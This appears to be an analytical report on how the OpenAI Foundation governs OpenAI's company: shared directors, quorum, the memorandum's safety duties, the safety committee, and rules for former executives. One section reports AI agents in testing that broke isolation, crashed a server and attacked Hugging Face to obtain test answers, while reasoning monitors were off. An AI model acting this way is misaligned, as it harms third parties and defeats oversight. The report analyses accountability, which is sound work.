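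Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026. Seven were also voting members of the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's in September. That brought the Foundation to 11 directors, the number *OpenAI Report Card* gave in October 2026.

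The overlap is complete on the company's side. Its board has nine voting members, and all nine are Foundation directors.

### Who could decide if the shared directors stepped aside

A board can act only if a minimum number of its members, called a quorum, take part. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs both OpenAI boards, sets the quorum at a majority of the whole board by default. Bylaws can lower it to one third, and a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation can lower it further. The 2025 memorandum has no quorum rule.

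| Foundation's board | Foundation-only directors | Majority quorum | One-third quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, 8 directors | 1 | needs 5 | needs 3 |
| October 2026, 11 directors | 2 | needs 6 | needs 4 |
| If two shared directors left the company's board | 4 | needs 6 | needs 4 |
| If four shared directors left the company's board | 6 | needs 6 | needs 4 |

Kolter and Christiano are therefore too few to form a quorum under either rule. Four shared directors would have to give up their company seats before the Foundation-only directors could meet the default rule by themselves. Section 4943(g), a narrow exemption from the limits on private foundations' business holdings, would also require six Foundation-only directors on a board of 11.

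Recruiting more outsiders is a much slower way to reach a majority. If all nine shared directors stayed, the Foundation would need ten directors who are not on the company's board, and its own board would grow to 19.

Under Delaware law, directors with a conflict can count towards the quorum, so the nine could attend and leave the vote to the other two. The board could also hand the decision to a committee. Since a 2025 amendment, when most of a board has a conflict, one way to protect a deal from legal challenge is to have a committee of at least two directors without conflicts approve it. Until Christiano arrived, the Foundation could not have formed such a committee from its Foundation-only directors, because Kolter was the only one.

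A committee of two is legal, but it cannot reach a majority if its members disagree, or meet if one of them is ill. The nine shared directors would also choose its members and define its task.

If the Foundation and the company had to agree on a price for the company to buy back some of the Foundation's shares, Kolter and Christiano could negotiate for the Foundation. But every voting director negotiating for the company would also owe loyalty to the Foundation, so the company could not form even a two-member committee free of that conflict.

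Delaware's courts do not relax a director's duties when the director sits on two boards. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's own information to write a study for Signal that concluded any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. They did not show the study to UOP's outside directors, and Signal offered $21. The Delaware Supreme Court found that Signal had dealt unfairly with UOP's other shareholders, and suggested that the result might have been different if UOP's outside directors had negotiated the price independently.

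Sharing directors also weakens the Foundation's main power, to appoint and remove the company's directors, because nine of the people who hold that power would be judging themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors became loyal mainly to the company.

The company's other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board (three of nine) in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove directors who care too much about the mission. The danger looks small for now. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the other investors held 74% of the votes at the restructuring, so holders of about nine-tenths of their shares would have had to agree. Microsoft alone could have blocked a removal,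 and the Foundation would have chosen any replacements. Among the Foundation's directors, only those who also sit on the company's board face this threat, since investors have no vote on the Foundation's board.

### One duty for safety decisions and two for everything else

Under paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves, and must act with loyalty and care as Delaware law defines them. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. When the same people act as company directors, they must usually balance that mission against investors' returns, so they may have to judge the same question by two different standards.

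Paragraph 8 removes this difference for safety and security issues. It requires the company's charter to make the board consider only the mission on these issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If delaying a model for safety reasons would cost the company $2 billion in sales, a shared director must ignore the loss in both roles. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the director must also ignore any loss to the charity's own wealth.

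This is the strongest protection in the memorandum against the effects of shared boards, because it gives the nine directors one duty instead of two. But somebody must first decide that a question is about safety. Halting a release clearly is, but cutting the budget for monitoring, signing a contract with the Pentagon or lobbying against a safety law might or might not be. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase "safety and security", and the campaign regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. The shared directors or the managers under them presumably classify these questions, and outsiders would rarely hear about a borderline case.

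A rule about what directors may consider is hard to enforce, because nobody can see their thinking. Six of the Foundation's directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the Foundation's warrant, with its 15-year target for the share price, gives the charity a reason to favour speed, which could bias decisions about releasing models.

Paragraph 21 requires every shared director to take an annual course on the duties owed to each board, taught by the company's Chief Compliance Officer and outside lawyers. The compliance officer knows the rules well, but works for the company that the Foundation should be supervising. A lawyer hired by the Foundation alone would not have that tie, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has such a lawyer. Good training could help a conscientious director notice which duty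 applies, but it will do very little about a director who notices and still puts the company first.

### How Christiano's appointment fits the memorandum

The memorandum calls for two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. One is the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Under paragraph 10, the chair cannot be a company director but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety and security. Kolter, who chairs the committee, can listen and presumably speak at company meetings but cannot vote.

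Under paragraph 14, "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

Whether this satisfies paragraph 14 depends on the word "current". If it means a director in office when the parties signed in October 2025, one of the shared directors had to give up a company seat, and Christiano, who joined almost eleven months later, does not count. If it means anyone in office when the deadline arrived, he does. The wording slightly favours the stricter reading, because "current" adds almost nothing on the looser one. But even OpenAI's critics have adopted the looser one. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the requirement as only just met, and Not For Private Gain leaves out "current" when it describes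 the commitment.

An outsider with Christiano's knowledge is probably more useful to the Foundation than an existing director who gives up a seat on one of the two boards. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The stricter reading would still have reduced the number of shared directors. OpenAI instead added three people to the Foundation's board in 2026 and put two of them on the company's board as well.

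Christiano also has a conflict of interest, because he advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI. Recusal is practical because the government has other staff, but it means losing an expert evaluator.

His appointment matters most on the safety committee, which he also joined. In June, Inside Philanthropy named two other members besides Kolter: Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Both sit on the company's board. If the membership has not otherwise changed, Foundation-only directors hold two of the committee's four seats, compared with two of 11 on the full board. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters (2025) that the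 committee needed more independence. He hoped for one that did not feel "any pull toward profits". The committee is now closer to what he wanted, but D'Angelo and Nakasone can together still block a majority.

### The case for shared boards

Supporters of shared boards can reasonably argue that a charity cannot supervise a company it does not understand, and that directors who attend the company's meetings understand it best. They can add that two boards with different members might give contradictory orders, and that what helps the charity or the company usually helps the other, because the charity owns a large part of the company.

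Sharing directors does keep the Foundation informed, because company directors hear about plans early, when the plans are still easy to change. But Kolter gets the same papers and attends the same meetings without a vote. So does Christiano, whom OpenAI made a non-voting observer although paragraph 10 guarantees that right only to the committee's chair. Paragraph 13 also obliges the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. The Foundation could extend the observer's rights to all its directors by contract. They would then be as well informed as they are now, without owing any duty to the company's investors.

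A shared board would prevent conflicting orders in an emergency. If one board ordered a model shut down and the other ordered it kept running, the staff would not know whom to obey. But the memorandum already settles many such disputes. The safety committee can halt a release, and the Foundation can replace the company's directors. If the two sides cannot agree on what staff and resources the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board makes the final decision.

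Having a single board did not prevent a crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation, so no separate company board could contradict it when it dismissed Sam Altman, but employees and investors resisted. Separate boards would not have prevented that resistance either. Supporters of shared directors also tend to overlook that when the Foundation approves a company decision, mostly the same people are approving their own work.

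The third claim, that commercial success funds the charity, comes up most often in OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI (2025) told the California Attorney General in May 2025 that control and a large shareholding would give the nonprofit "both technological and financial resources". In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) credited the restructuring with making significant resources possible, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

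But the charity gains from the company's success through its shares, and it would own the same shares if none of its directors sat on the company's board. So the claim is a reason to keep the stake, but not to have the same directors on both boards.

Taylor's argument also gives bad guidance on safety. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a cautious delay lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice what it planned to spend in a year. A director who took the argument seriously would see that loss as a reason to release the model. Paragraph 8 forbids that reasoning, so a company director who applied it to a safety decision would breach the company's charter.

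Some evidence from Denmark suggests that foundation-owned companies perform better financially when there is more distance between the company and its foundation. Industrial foundations control many companies there, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2013) compared 113 of these companies with one another, not with ordinary firms, using data from 2003 to 2008. They scored each company on "managerial distance", which combines several features of how a foundation is separated from its company. The relationship between greater distance and better financial performance was statistically significant.

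Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance from the company makes a foundation's board behave like an outside owner. The board sees the company mainly through its results, so it asks harder questions about them. This explanation counts against the view that a company does better when its foundation shares its directors.

The study may not show cause and effect, though. A company that grows and lists its shares will often acquire a more separate board, so success could be what creates the distance between foundation and company. Foundations with capable directors might also choose both more separation and better managers. And because the score combines several features, it cannot isolate the effect of shared directors.

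The Danish result needs even more care when applied to OpenAI, because the study measured financial performance, and few people worry that OpenAI's directors care too little about revenue. If distance from the company makes a foundation act more like an investor, separating OpenAI's boards could make the Foundation more interested in profit, unless the new directors were chosen for their commitment to the mission. The study is useful evidence against the business case for shared boards, but it is not evidence that separate boards make a company safer.

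### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

On paper, the committee can demand safety measures or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve actions that concern safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 resolution defining the committee's authority is public.

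The best evidence that the committee uses these powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Not For Private Gain quotes. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had held up a model. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is real but thin evidence of oversight, though it is more than many critics expected. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The resolution predates the restructuring by 13 months, so some of the delays may have happened under the old structure. A lack of pushback could mean the company respects the committee, or the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

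In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of its Astra model, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI evidently will give up a release for safety reasons, but management could have made that decision as easily as the committee.

The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the events leading up to it:

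| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another begin to communicate on an improvised message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
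| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face reported the attack publicly. The company later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and had accessed five customer datasets.

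The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. But its remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better isolation or an end to the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Either it was told and let the tests go on, or the warnings never reached it, even though seven directors sat on both boards in June and an observer had full access to the company's board papers.

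In fairness to the committee, staff who noticed the message board in May did not understand its significance, and a board with different members would probably not have heard about it either. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the failure was not unique to OpenAI's structure. The handling of the warnings in late June and early July is harder to excuse, because the company had by then connected the activity to its own test. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the incident.

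A committee of part-time directors can investigate very little without staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring. Inside Philanthropy's June list includes a chief financial officer, a director of operations and the heads of three grant and support programmes, but nobody responsible for oversight. The executive director post was still empty.

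Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably requests, so the Foundation has to ask first. This is narrower than the duty described in *OpenAI Report Card*, which interprets the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the Foundation requested twenty engineers to check the company's safety work, nine of its directors would be making that request to a company they also run. Borrowed engineers would also be a poor substitute for the Foundation's own, since their careers would depend on the company they were checking.

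At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It is reasonable for the nonprofit not to do its own research, but Taylor, who chairs both boards, left out the role that the memorandum gives to the Foundation's safety committee. In September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on when a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025 and also did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

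OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish one at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. No report was easy to find in early December, although OpenAI may have published one quietly. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to cover when the committee used its powers, what staff the committee has, when it learned of the security incidents, and how shared directors handle their two sets of duties. Even a complete report would still be the company's own account, and the memorandum does not require the Foundation to publish one on how well it supervises the company.

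### One lawsuit against both

On 16 November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company together over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing; Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

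The case rests on consumer protection and public nuisance law. California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged conduct. If California wins, the charity could have to pay for conduct in the company's laboratories.

The complaint refers to the two defendants jointly as "OpenAI", but their interests may well differ. If the company withheld the warnings from the safety committee, the Foundation's best defence might be to say so and demand that the company pay any penalty. If the committee knew about the warnings, the company might want to point that out. A lawyer acting only for the Foundation would want to investigate both possibilities early. But nine of the eleven directors who would instruct that lawyer also direct the company's defence, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, sit on the committee whose conduct is in question.

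## Cooling-off periods for former executives

If the OpenAI Foundation replaced some of the nine directors it shares with the company, people who had recently left the company would be obvious candidates, because they know the business and the current directors. A cooling-off period would make them wait a fixed time after leaving the company before taking a post at the foundation.

Like a cooling-off period, a look-back test counts the years since someone left the company, but a person who fails it can still take the post. The board just cannot call that person independent. A ban on returning stops a director or employee from moving back to the company after leaving the foundation. It is meant for people who might treat a future employer leniently, whereas a cooling-off period addresses loyalty to a past one.

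### What time can weaken

Executives who have just left a company tend to see problems as its managers do, partly because those managers are their friends and former staff. After a few years, many of those managers will have left too. Former executives' inside knowledge also goes out of date, so other directors no longer have to take their word for how the company works. This has a drawback, because the foundation needs inside knowledge to supervise the company.

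A cooling-off period also makes it less likely that former executives will have to judge their own decisions. If the Foundation investigated a safety test from 2026, a director who had approved that test at the company would have a strong reason to defend it. By 2029, most of the decisions the board reviewed would have been made by other people.

A cooling-off period can make a former executive's financial conflict worse. An executive who leaves with $20 million of shares and waits three years while the price doubles will join the foundation with $40 million at stake. Employees who leave usually forfeit unvested awards, which are shares a company has promised but not yet handed over. But a company might let someone who moves to its own foundation keep them, and it would then control part of the wealth of a person who is supposed to supervise it. Close friendships can also outlast any waiting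 period a lawmaker is likely to choose.

### Most existing rules only deny a label

The best-known rules on former executives come from stock exchanges, tax law and governance codes. The table gives the wording from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), Nasdaq's rule 5605 and section 4958 of the US tax code. The two Danish rows come from the Committee on Foundation Governance's *Anbefalinger for god Fondsledelse 2025* (2025), which covers foundations that own businesses, and Komitéen for god Selskabsledelse's *Bestyrelsens sammensætning, organisering og evaluering* (2024), which covers listed companies. The English wording for Danish foundations comes from the LEO Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation governance* (2026).

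| Rule | Period | Effect until the period ends |
|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | "is, or has been within the last three years, an employee" | The director does not count as independent |
| Nasdaq | "is, or at any time during the past three years was, employed" | The director does not count as independent |
| Section 4958 | Had substantial influence over the charity "at any time during the 5-year period" before a deal | The fair-value test still covers the person's deals with the charity |
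| Danish foundations | "within the past three years have been, a member of the executive board", or a senior employee | The director does not count towards the recommended one-third |
| Danish listed companies | Five years for former executives and senior employees | The director does not count towards the recommended half |

None of these rules keeps a former executive off a board. Section 4958 does not concern board seats, and its five-year period is based on when a person had influence over the charity, not when they worked at a company the charity owns.

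Italy's 1999 decree on banking foundations is stricter in one respect, because it bars people who run or supervise a foundation from also holding a management or supervisory post at the bank from which the foundation grew. That ban would rule out OpenAI's shared directors, but it does not require someone who resigns from the bank to wait before joining the foundation.

The lengths of cooling-off periods are compromises. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* reports that the New York exchange first proposed five years and cut the period to three before its rules became final. Denmark sets a longer period for listed companies than for foundations. If anything, foundations should have the longer one, because they have no owners, while a listed company's shareholders can vote out a bad board.

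The exchanges' tests are also a poor model for a charity, because they exist to protect shareholders from managers. Under the New York rules, even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director as independent, since a director who owns shares usually wants what other shareholders want. A director who received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the past three years is not independent, but pensions and deferred pay for earlier work don't count toward that limit. A former interim chief executive can count as independent immediately. A director's shares and deferred pay are among the biggest worries for a foundation that may have to accept a lower share price for safety.

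### How OpenAI would fare under the Danish recommendations

Denmark's recommendations suit a foundation better. Only the state regulator can remove a Danish foundation's director in the middle of a term, so the committee wants enough independent directors for the board to check itself. At least a third should be independent, a share that the 2025 revision made explicit, as *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* notes. Besides former executives, the list of people who normally fail includes:

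- anyone who has received substantial pay or grants from the foundation or its companies in the past five years, other than for sitting on the foundation's board
- anyone who has had a significant business relationship with them in the past year, for example as a customer or supplier
- anyone who has served on the foundation's board or in its management for more than 12 years.

The list therefore implies that a former executive's loyalty fades with time, while long-serving directors grow too close. Both can be true because the former executive has left the company and the long-serving director is still on the board.

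A board of 11, like the OpenAI Foundation's, would need four independent directors. Sam Altman would not qualify because he is a current executive. The five directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market would probably fail the business test, though the case against some is weaker. That leaves Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, so the three-year test no longer affects him.

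Five directors would be enough, but three of them also sit on the company's board. The Danish committee leaves each foundation to decide whether such directors are independent, and tells it to put substance before form. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, took a strict view of a similar case. Its *Recommendations on Foundation Governance* (2024) classed the foundation's chair as not independent because he also chaired its holding company. If OpenAI took the same view, at most two of its 11 directors would count as independent.

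OpenAI would clearly not meet another Danish recommendation, that fewer than half of a foundation's directors should sit on the board of a company it controls. The Danish committee argues that a foundation needs some distance from the company's board to supervise the company as an owner. Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board. At the LEO Foundation, one of the seven directors not elected by employees sits on the board of the drugmaker LEO Pharma.

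Danish foundations may ignore a recommendation if they explain why and describe what they do instead. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, gives most of its directors one-year terms, not the recommended two to four years, and says this helps it coordinate changes across the group's boards. The regulator can demand an explanation if a foundation gives none or an obviously groundless one, but it can't make the foundation follow the recommendation. This system depends heavily on embarrassment, so it may work less well on the OpenAI Foundation, which has already put up with a good deal of it.

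### The former chief executive who took over at Novo Nordisk

Lars Rebien Sørensen was chief executive of Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. The Novo Nordisk Foundation chose him for its board before he left the company, according to Novo Holdings' *Lars Rebien Sørensen nominated to join the Boards of Directors* (2016). He joined in March 2017, about three months after stepping down. The foundation cited his "many competencies and long-standing experience" in explaining the choice. He became its chair in July 2018, 18 months after leaving the company, and also chaired its investment company, Novo Holdings.

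In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down, as the company lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. Sørensen joined the company's board as an observer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation planned to nominate him in 2026 to serve as a full director for two to three years. By October the foundation and the board had fallen out over how fast to replace directors, and the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors left. Lund told shareholders that the two sides could not agree on "governance principles" or on the board's future membership, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025).

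On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair of the company. He remained chair of the foundation, and nobody had held both posts before. The result was in little doubt because the foundation had 77% of the votes, although it owned only about 28% of the share capital.

Sørensen's supporters can point out that the company's shares had fallen 56% in a year. Hipwell and Parker (2025), in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*, quote him as calling the board's slow response to changes in the American market "a huge failure". A foundation run by scientists and civic leaders might not have seen the problem as early, or had the confidence to replace seven directors. Sørensen also promised to serve all shareholders and told them he wanted to make himself "redundant as quickly as possible", according to Virginia Business. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency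 Profile* explains that he gave up the chair of Novo Holdings so that he would not lead all three levels of the group.

His critics saw a former chief executive using a charity's votes to take back his old company. An analyst told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation had "carte blanche to do whatever they want", although it claimed to keep the company at arm's length. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the company's third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that California's teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes.

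The new board gives the critics a good argument. Novo Nordisk (2025) listed five members besides the four directors elected by employees. Three of the five held senior posts on the owner's side or were due to take one. Sørensen had chaired the foundation since 2018, Kasim Kutay ran Novo Holdings, and Novo Holdings had said that Britt Meelby Jensen would become its vice chair. During Sørensen's time as chair, the foundation's votes had dominated elections to the board he was now criticising. If that board was a huge failure, the foundation was partly responsible, and he was badly placed to say so.

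A cooling-off period would have made little difference in Sørensen's case. He could have joined the foundation in January 2020 after a three-year wait, or in January 2022 after a five-year wait. By the time he became the company's chair, he had been out of the chief executive's job for almost nine years. Either a ban on returning or a rule against chairing both boards would have stopped him. The foundation's 2024 report did not mention his years as chief executive when it explained why he was not independent, because they no longer counted under the three-year test.

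Of the seven Novo Nordisk Foundation directors whom employees did not elect, the foundation itself counted three as not independent in 2024. Critics of OpenAI have contrasted the OpenAI Foundation with the Danish foundation, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy described as having "a fully independent board". The Danish foundation was still far more separate from its company than the OpenAI Foundation is.

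### How former chief executives behave as directors

Research on ordinary companies gives some support to both sides. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan (2011), in *Former CEO Directors*, found that companies with a former chief executive on the board had better accounting results on average. Their boards were also more likely to replace a successor who performed badly, and some brought the former chief executive back after very poor results. Something similar happened at Novo Nordisk. But successful chief executives are more likely to get board seats, so it is hard to tell how much their presence helps.

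Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, studied 181 changes of chief executive at high-technology companies. When the predecessor stayed on as chair, the successor made fewer strategic changes and the company's performance changed less, in either direction. Former chief executives apparently protect what they built, which is a problem if the foundation needs to question it.

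Both studies concern people who stayed on the board of the company they had led, not people who moved to a charity that owned it. They also measure business results, as does Hansmann and Thomsen's Danish study. A former OpenAI executive might make the Foundation a better investor and still be too slow to stop a dangerous release.

### Wojciech Zaremba's move to the OpenAI Foundation

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation named Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead its work on AI resilience, or preparing society for the risks of advanced AI. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) described him as one of the few co-founders still working for the company, so there was no gap between his company and foundation roles. By June, according to Inside Philanthropy, his programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity,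 model safety and the effects of AI on children.

The last two subjects include harm from OpenAI's own products. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, a grant for outside research on how agents escape their test environments would have paid for scrutiny of his former colleagues' work. If he kept shares in the company, which isn't clear, a damaging study could also cost him money.

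Zaremba has publicly urged rival AI companies to test one another's models. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe," he wrote in June. This view is welcome in someone who gives out safety grants, but it does not show which grants he would turn down.

A rule written only for directors would not cover Zaremba, because he is an employee. Employees have less power than directors, since the board can overrule or dismiss them. But the head of a grant programme decides which applications reach the board, and the board cannot overrule rejections it does not see. There is a good case for covering the executive director and anyone who selects grants for research on the company's products, but a much weaker one for covering a director of operations.

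With a three-year wait, Zaremba could not have started until March 2029. The Foundation would have needed someone else to choose the first $130 million of grants, probably someone less experienced with advanced models but freer to embarrass OpenAI. The same rule would probably have excluded Anna Makanju, who joined in April 2026 to run the civil society programme after leading global policy and then global impact at OpenAI. It would not have affected the only other programme head, Jacob Trefethen, who came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

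The benefit would also have been smaller than it looks, because Zaremba's replacement would still have answered to a board that includes Altman. Keeping a former executive out of a staff job for three years makes little sense while the current chief executive helps supervise that job. If the Foundation adopts a cooling-off period, it should apply it to board members first.

### Whether AI knowledge can survive a wait

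The most serious objection to waiting periods in this field is that few people understand advanced AI, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI three years before Zaremba's appointment would have left in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. Since then, models have gone from answering questions to working for hours on their own, so a safety expert who had spent those years outside the field would not be much use.

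But people can keep up with AI during the cooling-off period. Christiano kept working on AI safety after he left OpenAI, so his knowledge was still current when he joined the Foundation's board about five years later. Kolter has kept up with the field from a university. A foundation needs only a handful of such directors, so the scarcity of qualified people is a weaker objection to cooling-off periods for the board than for a staff that has to grow quickly.

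The foundation can also hire from other companies in the industry. In November 2026 Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation, which owns a large part of the drugmaker Lundbeck, picked Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, as its next chief executive (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). He knows the drug industry but has no past decisions at Lundbeck to defend. The equivalent for the OpenAI Foundation would be someone from Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but that person might hold shares in a competitor and could gain from a decision that slowed OpenAI down.

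Few candidates can go without pay for a three-year cooling-off period, and the best-paid jobs for them are at other AI companies. If the period is badly designed, they could end it with shares in a different AI company and loyalty to it, in place of their old ones.

### Alternatives to a wait

Divestment addresses the financial conflict of interest, which waiting can make worse. If the Foundation had required Zaremba to sell any OpenAI shares and give up any unvested awards before he started, he could have begun within months. He would still have had friends at the company and pride in it, but no financial reason to avoid a grant that was awkward for OpenAI. Divestment is harder at a private company, where employees can usually sell only when the company arranges it. Sellers may also owe a large tax bill all at once. The US government lets its own officials postpone capital gains tax when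 they sell to avoid a conflict of interest, but people who join a foundation get no such relief. Even so, for staff, divestment combined with a few years' ban on returning to the company looks better than a long wait.

An advisory role would give the foundation a former executive's knowledge without giving that person a vote. This works best when the foundation has other experts who can disagree. If only the adviser understands the technology, the lack of a vote hardly matters. Advisory roles can also grow, as when Sørensen went from observer to chair of Novo Nordisk in six months.

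A cap would let some former executives join the board immediately but keep them a minority. Denmark's one-third recommendation is a weak version, since it would allow seven of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors to be former executives. The US Treasury proposed in 1965 to hold donors and their associates to a quarter of a foundation's board, and the same limit on former executives would allow two. But a cap on seats doesn't limit the influence of the chair, who sets the agenda and speaks for the foundation. A cap of a quarter would have let Sørensen onto the Danish foundation's board, since he was one of several directors. A foundation that wants former executives' knowledge without giving them control could therefore offer them ordinary seats but bar them from the chair for much longer than three years.

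## Legal limits on holdings in one company

The OpenAI Foundation keeps almost all its assets in one company. Lawmakers who want to limit such holdings have to decide what to measure, because a foundation can own a very small share of a company and still have all its assets in that company's stock.

A charity whose only asset is $1 million of Microsoft stock has all its wealth in one company but owns a tiny fraction of that company. A rich foundation can own the whole of a small bakery and have little of its wealth in it. Voting power can differ from both measures. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77% of the votes in its company with 28% of the capital. The gap was once even wider at OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the whole business before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, relying on reporting from 2023, puts its equity at that time at about 2%.

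| Measure | The OpenAI Foundation's position | Main rule that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's ordinary equity | 26% at the restructuring | Section 4943, in some cases |
| Share of the votes for directors | All of them, through Class N stock | Section 4943 |
| Share of the foundation's own assets | Nearly 100% | Italy's one-third cap, and the American duty to diversify |

The last figure comes from comparing two reports. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives $167 billion for the whole charity, and EconoTimes gives the same sum for the charity's interests in OpenAI alone.

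Section 4943 of the US tax code limits how much of a company a foundation can own, while the Italian rule limits how much of its assets a foundation can hold in one company, so a foundation can easily comply with one rule and break the other.

### How section 4943 works

Congress passed the limit in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a business by giving it to their own foundation, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4943*. It covers private foundations, some supporting organisations, and donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts whose donors recommend the grants. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity.

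The calculation starts with votes, which the tax authorities normally measure by the power to elect directors. The regulation (IRS, 2010 edition) gives the example of a company where one class of stock elects three of the eight directors. A foundation that owns a fifth of that class holds 7.5% of the voting stock (one fifth of three eighths).

A foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. Indirect holdings count too. In an example from the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation's manager owns half of one company, which owns 80% of another. The manager therefore counts as holding 40% of the second company, which uses up the foundation's whole allowance. A foundation may hold any amount of non-voting stock, but only while its insiders together hold no more than 20% of the votes.

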